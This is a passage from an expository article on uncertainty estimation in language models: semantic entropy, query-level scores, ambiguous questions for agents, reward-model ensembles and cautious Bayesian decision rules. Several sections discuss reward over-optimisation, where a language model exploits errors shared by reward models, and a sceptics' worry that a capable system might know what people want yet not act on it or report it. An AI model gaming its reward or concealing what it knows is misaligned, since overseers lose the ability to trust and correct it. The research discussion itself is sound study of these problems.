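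The epistemic estimate also behaved oddly. It was higher for individual steps in text that led to wrong answers, as one would hope, but lower for the final answer when that answer was wrong. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues interpret the lower estimate as a sign that the wrong answers were closer to the training data. They may be right, but the score can't confirm this, because it uses the identity matrix in place of Σ and so has no separate record of what the training data constrained.

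### Measures that leave the weights alone

Many popular measures are based on how much a single model's answers vary, and don't account for parameter uncertainty. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to the same question and group those that mean the same thing, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They compute the entropy over the groups. A simple version based on counts gives 0.61 nats if seven answers mean Paris and three mean Lyon, and zero if all ten mean Paris.

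Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording. Farquhar and colleagues intended it to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. They say it does not help when a model is consistently wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which a model repeated the same incorrect answer five times, so the semantic entropy was zero. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current methods share this limitation because they measure a model's consistency with itself.

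*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate whether a model can answer a question before it generates an answer. The method prompts the model to reply only "yes" or "no" to whether it can answer accurately, then averages the probability of "yes" across many layers and token positions, giving most weight to the last layer and last token. On a model with 14 billion parameters, the average AUROC for telling questions it would answer correctly from the rest was 0.668, slightly below the 0.685 for the probability of the whole answer, which requires generating that answer first. The method took 0.3 seconds per mathematics problem, while methods that need a full answer took between 10 and 181 seconds. This speed makes the score useful for deciding when to look something up, but a misconception common in the training text could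 produce a confident "yes" as easily as a confident wrong answer.

| Measure | What varies | A mistake it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior over an adapter | The weights added in fine-tuning | One stored in the original weights |
| Gradient length | All the weights, very slightly | One with a probability near 1 |
| Semantic entropy | The random choice of tokens | One that recurs in every sample |
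| Query-level uncertainty | Nothing; it averages internal "yes" probabilities | One on a question the model rates as easy |

Variation in a model's answers can also be harmless, because some questions have several correct answers. For example, heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct when a model is asked for one component of the fire triangle. Tomov and colleagues collected questions like this and used Wikipedia to estimate a "true" distribution of answers, which for this question was 35 per cent heat, 36 per cent fuel and 29 per cent oxygen. They define epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution from this one.

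On TriviaQA, where each question has one answer, semantic entropy correctly ranked pairs of questions by this divergence 73 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the model. On one of the ambiguous sets, its accuracy was 52 to 59 per cent. The accuracy of mutual information, computed from an ensemble of three different language models, fell from at least 85 per cent to about 50, which is no better than guessing. This happens because, as Bickford Smith and colleagues explain, a model's own probabilities can't show how far they are from the true ones. When a model splits its answers evenly between three options, for example, its divergence is zero if the true distribution is also an even split and 1.10 nats if only one option is right.

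The definition is debatable, though. A model that always answered "heat" would never be wrong, yet its divergence would be infinite. The result shows that variation is a poor guide to whether a model matches the frequencies in Wikipedia, but users may not want such a match.

### Agents that can ask a question

A chatbot can resolve some ambiguity by asking follow-up questions, as in the earlier example. In *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue more broadly that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty fits interactive systems badly, because which uncertainty counts as reducible depends on what the system can still do in the conversation.

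One of their examples is a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. If only two countries are plausible, both are equally likely, and their release dates differ, the uncertainty about the answer is 0.693 nats. More training text would not reduce this, because the model doesn't know which country the user means, but asking the user would remove it. They cite a finding that 56 per cent of the test questions in a collection of real Google queries are ambiguous. In another study they cite, the best model detected ambiguous questions with 57 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That model, a version of GPT-3.5, is several generations old, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems.

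Kirchhof and colleagues want research on which questions a system should ask and when it should stop, since a user may not have the answer or may lose patience. If uncertainty remains, they want the system to describe the remaining possibilities and what would decide between them. They accept that a number is better when the recipient is another program.

The decision-based account of Bickford Smith and colleagues can cover most of this by treating a question to the user as another way of collecting data. But it can't determine how burdensome the question is, which depends on the user.

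### Penalising disagreement about reward

In alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, the unfamiliar inputs often come from the training process itself. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choice:

probability that A beats B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score the reward model gives an answer, and σ is the logistic function. They then train a language model to produce answers with high scores. This training favours high-scoring answers even when they are unlike any that the raters compared.

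Picking the highest-scoring answer favors answers the reward model overestimates, even if its errors are random. Suppose 1,000 answers all have a true value of 0, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 3.2 on average, and all of it is error. Averaging five reward models with independent errors lowers this to about 1.4. If the five models share half of their error variance, the highest score is about 2.5. If they share all of it, averaging doesn't lower the score, and the models agree perfectly despite the error.

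Disagreement among reward models can serve as a penalty. One version subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean score, and another uses the lowest score. The table shows both for three reward models, with the variance multiplied by one quarter in the first version.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Mean minus penalty | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Strange, with separate errors | 6, 3, 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
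| Strange, with a shared error | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Either penalty stops the optimiser from preferring the second answer to the first. Neither has any effect on the third.

Scores from different reward models also need a common zero before they can be compared. Adding 10 to every score from one model would not change its predicted choices, which depend only on differences between scores, but it would create a large variance across the models. Subtracting each model's score for the same reference answer removes this meaningless disagreement.

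The first tests date from 2023. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human raters, so they could measure the true value of every answer. When they picked the highest-scoring of many sampled answers, penalising disagreement among the ensemble's reward models almost eliminated the damage from over-optimisation. With reinforcement learning, this penalty reduced the damage, and combining it with a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented the damage. These results still held when they flipped a quarter of the training labels. However, the same larger model supplied the labels and scored the results, so the training target was correct by construction.

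Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Reward models that performed alike on familiar data gave very different scores once optimisation had shifted the language model's answers, which is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. Ensembles helped, especially when their members were pretrained separately rather than only fine-tuned with different seeds. They did not eliminate the problem, because the language model learned to exploit errors that all the members shared.

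To find such errors, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to produce poor, unusual answers that a reward model scored highly, then added those answers to the reward model's training data. Later optimisation became more stable. In Young's terms, this is data from a different source, which can remove uncertainty that additional ordinary comparisons would leave. The method works only for answers that someone or something can reliably identify as poor.

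Samplawski and colleagues (2026) found that Bayesian adapters help most when data are scarce. They did not test reward models, but a reward model is usually a fine-tuned language model, so their finding suggests that the benefit for reward models would shrink as developers collect more comparisons, even if the comparisons cover the same narrow range of answers.

### Agreement on the wrong target

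Even in a perfect ensemble of reward models, the spread among the models measures only how far training leads them to the same answer, not whether the training target was right. If raters tend to prefer flattering answers, enough comparisons will teach every model to score flattery highly. The models will then agree with one another and accurately predict what raters choose, but it will remain uncertain whether those choices reflect what the raters want.

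Measuring noise in the ratings shows how often raters disagree, but not whether they share a bias. To represent uncertainty about such a bias, a system would have to treat the ratings as evidence about what people want and consider more than one hypothesis about how the two are related.

A network also shouldn't be as uncertain as possible about every unfamiliar input. Suppose a network trained only on handwritten digits receives the letter "B". Many tests would reward it for giving all ten digits a probability of 0.1. But if the writer meant a digit, it was probably an 8, or conceivably a 1 and a 3 run together, and almost certainly not a 2. If it was an 8, a prediction that gives 8 a probability of 0.7 has a log loss of 0.36, compared with 2.30 for the even split. If the writer meant the letter, no digit is right and the network should reject the image. Rejecting it is a separate decision,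 which an even split over the digits expresses poorly.

Likewise, an answer can be unlike anything in the comparisons used to train a reward model and still be obviously abusive or helpful. A penalty that treats novelty as uncertainty will keep a language model close to answers that people have already rated, which is safer but gives up good answers nobody had thought of.

### The case for cautious Bayesian systems

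Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, has made Bayesian prediction central to a research programme on safe AI. The approach is attractive because a Bayesian system can give weight to several explanations of its data at once, including unlikely ones under which an action would be disastrous.

Suppose one hypothesis about the raters, with a prior probability of 0.9, is that they want what they choose, and the other is that they choose flattery without wanting it. Both predict the same choices, so further comparisons leave these probabilities unchanged. If an extremely flattering answer is worth 5 under the first hypothesis and −5 under the second, its expected value is 4, and a system that maximises expected value will give it. A cautious system, which avoids anything harmful under a sufficiently plausible hypothesis, will not. Bayesian updating retains the second hypothesis,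 but a separate decision rule is needed to make the system cautious.

Such a rule can have a guarantee that holds even when the new input does not resemble the old ones. Suppose the true hypothesis has prior probability π and the system updates exactly by Bayes' rule. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the posterior of the true hypothesis ever falls below δπ is at most δ. If π = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a system that heeds every hypothesis with a posterior above 0.0005 will heed the true one throughout with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

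This approach makes the system very cautious. As many as 2,000 hypotheses can each have a probability of 0.0005, and if any one of them is enough to block an action, the system may do almost nothing. Raising the threshold allows more actions but may exclude the true hypothesis.

Sceptics object that the guarantee holds only if the prior contains the true hypothesis, and that ensuring this is the hard part. As with any Bayesian neural network, confidence away from the data also depends on the prior. If the prior is the one that a standard neural network implies, the posterior will contain many networks that rely on the same accidental patterns as an ordinary ensemble, and it is hard to see what the extra effort achieves. Sceptics also point out that a capable system might correctly predict what people want and still not act on it or report it, and that disagreement between hypotheses does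 not protect against this.

Defenders of the Bayesian approach can reasonably reply that ensembles are likely to miss improbable hypotheses that a direct search could find. Five samples from the posterior have only a 0.25 per cent chance of including a hypothesis with probability 0.0005, and a 95 per cent chance would require about 6,000 samples. A method that searches directly for plausible hypotheses under which an action is harmful could find it with far less computation. A Bayesian system might also have a prior that people can read and correct, so someone could add the hypothesis about flattery by hand. Sceptics reply that an ensemble of readable models would offer much the same benefit, so most of the value comes from making the models readable.
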